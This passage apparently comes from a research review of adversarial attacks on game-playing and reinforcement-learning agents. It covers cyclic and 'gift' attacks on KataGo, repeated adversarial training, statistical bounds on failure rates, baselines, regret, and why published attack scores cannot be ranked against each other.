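| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, continuing the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
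| Different network architecture | Cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

**Hand-made positions.** In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture, and a dead enemy group comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks forbidden moves, so it had the information to avoid this. The attack becomes much less effective when KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits.

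Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to the training data in early 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the gift adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the new network. The retrained adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, using larger rings.

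Wang and colleagues had guessed from the progress of their own retraining that a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network might take about 10,000 GPU-days. The victims had different designs, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the quick success against a later network suggests such forecasts are weak evidence that a defence is secure.

**Repeated adversarial training.** In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, the defended network beat all the adversaries it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games. It also became slightly weaker at normal Go, losing 66% of its games to the network it started from.

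The next adversary in the series still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained two separate adversaries without exposing them to the intermediate versions. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, so relying on them for testing would have made the network seem much safer with deep search than it was.

Training the nine adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much compute as the nine rounds of defence. The adversaries varied the size, place and contents of the ring, and each variation was new to KataGo. But a person who knew how to beat one of the defended versions would almost certainly know how to beat them all. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these results, Wu also puts the separately trained "atari" attack, which won 81% of its games, in the same cyclic family.

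KataGo and the other beaten programs probably all use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. This might explain why they misjudge a large ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With tens of thousands of visits, it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

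The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the victim at 512 visits without retraining. After another 409 GPU-days of training, a new version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The 467% in the table is high because the victim trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the adversary's total includes the original attack on KataGo.

Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness, although a deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause, because a program that practises only against itself rarely encounters rings and never faces an opponent that can exploit them. They have not tested this explanation. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the victim keep learning while under attack.

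Adversaries trained against one defended network sometimes beat another network. The last adversary in the nine-round series won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The gift adversary won no games against the mid-2022 network or the transformer, even when they had only four visits.

Pelrine reproduced several of the new attacks by hand. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger ring, but an earlier variant took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He managed the gift attack only against KataGo with a single visit. The training on hand-made positions has therefore made some attacks harder for people to carry out, but it has not removed the weakness.

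### KataGo and its rivals in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but the researchers left them out because their software could not yet run them. Their results make it likely that the larger networks had some cyclic weakness at first, but don't show how a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026 would perform against these attacks.

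The older network is still in use. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) uses it to judge which side is ahead in 200,000 positions from games between strong players. Rings are rare in such games, so the weakness probably matters little there. It would matter more if someone used the network to judge games in which a player was trying to exploit it. Wang and colleagues also beat the final networks of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so those networks still have the same weakness when people run them today. The owners of closed programs such as FineArt may have changed them since.

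In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin won that game by protecting his early lead. He won the third by 11.5 points with a plan to avoid fights and hold secure territory, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

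Neither account describes a cyclic attack, so the match provides little evidence about whether KataGo is still vulnerable to one. KataGo remains strong in ordinary play, since the best human player needed a two-stone head start to beat it narrowly. By contrast, Pelrine used the cyclic method to beat an earlier KataGo-based program after giving it a nine-stone head start.

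## Judging what an attack result shows

KataGo could win thousands of ordinary games and still lose to someone who knew the cyclic attack. Whether testing finds a failure depends on which situations the tester tries. Successful attacks also need careful interpretation.

### When no failure turns up

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ in each episode, and a tester runs $N$ independent episodes without a failure. To find the largest $p$ that is still plausible, set the chance of such a clean record to 5%:

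$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If an agent completes $N$ random test episodes without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/N$. The median humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues tested fails once in 110,000 episodes. For that agent, the expected number of failures in 300,000 random episodes is 2.73, and the chance of seeing none is 6.5%. A tester would need about 330,000 episodes without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1 in 110,000.

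People easily underestimate these numbers. Uesato and colleagues describe a company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. If its car crashes exactly that often, it still has a 37% chance of completing 100 million miles without a crash. The company would need 300 million clean miles for 95% confidence. (Their appendix says that a tester who runs $2/p$ episodes has a better than even chance of seeing no failure. By their own formula the chance is about 14%.)

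The bound has several conditions:

- **The episodes must be independent.** Running 50 starting conditions 200 times each gives 10,000 episodes, but says little about any other start.
- **The agent must stay the same.** If a developer fixes a failure and resumes testing, the earlier episodes came from a different agent and the count goes back to zero.
- **The tester must not pick the agent for its clean record.** If 50 versions all fail at a rate of $3/N$, there is a 92% chance that at least one gets through $N$ episodes cleanly. The chosen version needs fresh episodes.

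The bound also covers only the distribution that the tester sampled. Let $q$ be the share of ordinary episodes that contain some dangerous situation, and $f$ the agent's failure probability in those episodes. Since $qf$ can't exceed the overall failure rate,

$$f \le \frac{3}{Nq}$$

With 10,000 clean episodes, a situation that comes up once in 1,000 could still make the agent fail 30% of the time. For one that comes up once in 10,000, the formula gives 3, which is no limit because a failure rate can't exceed 1. An opponent who can bring the situation about at will cares about $f$, the failure rate within that situation, and not the overall rate, so a bound from random testing is almost no guide to how often such an opponent would succeed.

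### What successful and failed attacks prove

Let $L(\theta, \psi)$ be how often attacker $\psi$ beats an agent with parameters $\theta$. For any attacker,

$$L(\theta, \psi) \le \max_{\psi'} L(\theta, \psi')$$

A trained attack gives a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, and a better attacker can only raise that bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which concerns very large groups of agents, trains three attackers by different methods for 50,000 episodes each, reports the strongest, and still calls the result a lower bound. A tester who does the same should score the strongest attacker again on new episodes, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high.

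An upper bound requires the true worst-case opponent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes this opponent exactly by linear programming, which is practical only for sufficiently small games. For larger games, methods such as the one in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) learn a best response instead, which gives only a lower bound.

A failed attack does little to show that an agent is robust, because the attacker may have trained badly. For example, the adversary trained on the power-grid agent NANYANG did less damage to NANYANG than one trained on a different agent. Results can also change with the attacker's strength. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), attackers with only a few samples of each agent's play were less successful against two reinforcement learning agents than against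 one trained by supervised learning, but the difference was less clear with the best attackers found. According to the paper, agents could also resist the weaker attackers without playing well, by following prearranged moves and ganging up on anyone who deviates.

A failed attack is more informative if the same attack, with the same budget, has already succeeded against a similar agent with a known weakness. Without this check, the failure could be due to a broken attack rather than a robust agent.

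A defence changes $\theta$, but the old attacker was trained against the previous value. Its score against the defended agent is still only a lower bound on the agent's vulnerability, and probably a poor one. KataGo's developer had almost stopped one cyclic adversary, but the adversary won most of its games again after being retrained. Yet Standen and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated many defences only against the attack each was designed to stop.

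The new attacker should get at least the original budget, and it is worth training one version from the old attacker and another from scratch. Against the KataGo network defended over nine rounds, the attacker trained from the old one won 59% of games, while the one trained from scratch won 4% at the same search depth. The tester should also try other kinds of attack. Schott and colleagues describe work by Erdem and Üre in which agents trained against attacks on observations alone, or on actions alone, were still vulnerable to an attacker that split one budget between the two.

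### Baselines

An attack's score means little until the tester knows what would have happened without it, or with something much simpler in its place.

| Baseline | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| No attack | The agent was failing anyway |
| Random actions by the attacker | Any disturbance would have done as much damage |
| A strong normal opponent | The agent loses this often to ordinary good play |
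| A simple heuristic, such as lying still or cutting the busiest power line | A trained attacker was unnecessary |
| A reference agent in the victim's place | The situation was hopeless for anyone |

The same attack can look strong against one baseline and weak against another. The adversary in You Shall Not Pass beat both of its baselines, winning 86% of games while a normal blocker won 47% and random opponents won almost none. In Kick and Defend, a 50% win rate would be no achievement, because even a limp goalkeeper often wins. On the larger power grid, the learned adversary barely beat the rule of cutting heavily loaded lines when attacking the agent KAIST.

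To check whether the attacker wins through skill, the tester can play it against other opponents, as the Go researchers did, or repeat the masking test, which hides the attacker from the victim. A comparison with a normal opponent doesn't settle this.

Each baseline must work under the same limits as the attack. Phan and colleagues replaced more of the team with trained antagonists than with random ones, which made the trained ones look better. Random baselines can also be hard to beat. Standen and colleagues tested methods for choosing which messages between agents to corrupt, and when and how to corrupt them, but these improved the attack in only half of 30 scenarios.

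### Why published scores can't be ranked

The studies in this field report different quantities, and each depends on something that the number leaves out.

| Measure | Example | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 86% for the adversary in You Shall Not Pass | How often a normal opponent wins |
| Survival steps | 35 for KAIST on the larger grid | The episode's maximum length and how often the attacker may act |
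| Completion rate | 33% of the remaining factory agents | How many agents the tester replaced |
| Episodes to failure | 33 for the humanoid | The training records behind the search |
| Normalised reward | −80.8 for KAIST | Where the scale puts zero |

Which attack looks stronger, the one on the humanoid or the one on the runner, depends on whether one compares final failure rates or increases over a baseline. The search took a median of 33 episodes to find a failure, which means that the humanoid fell in about 3% of the selected episodes, while the adversary had an 86% win rate against the runner. But the search made failures about 3,100 times as frequent as random testing did, whereas the runner lost to the adversary less than twice as often as to a normal blocker.

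A percentage drop in reward can mislead because it depends on where the scale puts zero. The learned adversary cut the KAIST agent's reward from 41.2 to −80.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, a fall of 296%. Adding 100 to every score would make the fall 86% without changing anything about the agent.

"Exploitability" doesn't have a fixed meaning either. Liu and colleagues use the victim's worst-case reward with the sign reversed. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses the average amount that players could gain by switching to their best responses:

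$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\Big[\max_{\pi'_i} u_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\Big]$$

Here $I$ is the set of players, $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ are the other players' policies. This number is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium, whereas Liu and colleagues' number can be negative for a good agent.

Attack budgets differ just as much. The original adversarial policies trained for 20 million steps, the stronger Go adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, and the power-grid adversary could act once every 50 steps. These budgets can't be converted to a common unit. A tester can compare attacks by running them on the same agent, but not by comparing scores across papers.

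### Regret as a common measure

In the survey, Standen and colleagues suggest regret as a better measure than reward or win rate for action perturbations. Regret is the difference between the best action the agent could have taken and the one it took. For a fixed attacker, one way to write it is

$$\text{regret}_t = V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$$

where $V^*(s_t)$ is the most reward that any policy could still expect from state $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the most it could expect after taking action $a_t$. When the attacker has replaced the action, regret at that step measures the damage done by the replacement. Regret at later steps measures how badly the agent recovers. In a natural attack the victim chooses every action, so all the regret comes from its own choices.

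The expected regret, summed over an episode with the usual discounting, equals the best possible reward against this attacker minus the victim's actual reward. The earlier invented game, in which an opponent either stands or lies down, shows why this is useful. The victim's best reply in both cases is to always run.

| Opponent | Opponent's win rate | Victim's win rate | Best possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
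| Stands | 53% | 47% | 50% | 0.03 |
| Lies down | 61% | 39% | 90% | 0.51 |

The win rates differ by only eight percentage points, but the victim could have avoided most of its losses to the other opponent and almost none of its losses to the standing one. Regret also accounts for cases where no policy could succeed. If an antagonist stays on the only conveyor belt to a machine, no policy can reach the machine, so the victim's regret for failing to reach it is zero.

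Computing $V^*$ is hard because it requires knowing how to play perfectly against the attacker. A tester can estimate it by freezing the attacker, training a new agent against it and measuring that agent's reward. The new agent will probably fall short of perfect play, so the estimated regret will usually be too low. MADRID tries existing reference policies instead, which takes less work but can miss more of the regret. Finding the regret at each step takes far more work, because the tester must return the simulator to every state and try the alternatives.

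The tester must also give the ideal player the same observations as the victim. In poker, the best action in hindsight depends on the opponent's cards, which the victim can't see, so it would be unfair to count missing that action as an error.

### Are natural attacks the least effective?

The survey's ranking of natural attacks as the least effective kind rests on opinion, and logic alone can't settle the question because each kind of attacker can do something the other can't. An attacker who can rewrite everything the victim sees can trigger any action in the victim's repertoire, but can't physically block a doorway as an opponent in the environment can. The opponent, however, can only show the victim things that are really there.

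A fair comparison would run both kinds of attack on the same frozen victims, with the same measure of damage, the same amount of training and a random baseline for each. Giving the attackers equal power during the episode is harder. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) can compare observation attacks with one another at equal noise levels because they all change the same pixels. An opponent's moves have no equivalent noise level. Schott and colleagues describe different kinds of limit even for perturbation attacks, depending on whether they change pixels, other observed features or the environment's dynamics.

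They also mention reward-preserving attacks, which might help. These attacks must leave a set share of the original reward within reach. Both attackers could do whatever they like, provided an ideal player could still earn, say, 80% of the normal reward. Checking this would be about as hard as computing regret.

No study up to 2026 appears to have made the full comparison. Li and colleagues come closest, having tested observation attacks and learned hostile policies on the same trained teams. But the hostile policy has at most a 20% share in an agent's actions, so it isn't a full natural attack. That share also can't be compared with the limit on the size of a change to an observation, even though both are set at 0.2. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* uses one attack method both to alter inputs and to control an opponent, but on different victims.

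Their results cast doubt on any universal ranking of attacks, since the most effective attack may depend on the victim. Teams trained with MADDPG, which adds noise to actions throughout training, coped better with disturbed actions, while teams trained with MAPPO or the related HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations.

The masking test in *Adversarial Policies* offers a small hint about how observation perturbations compare with natural attacks, although it had a different purpose. The test replaced what the runner saw of a normal blocker with a fixed position, which is a crude observation perturbation. This raised the blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, while the natural attack reached 86% against the same kind of runner. The fixed position was not optimised to do harm, so a trained perturbation might beat both.

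A good experiment would be to train an attacker that alters only the numbers describing the blocker, within the range of positions a real blocker could take, while the actual blocker lies limp on the ground. This attacker and the original adversary would then influence the same part of the runner's observation. Training it with the original adversary's budget should take only hours.
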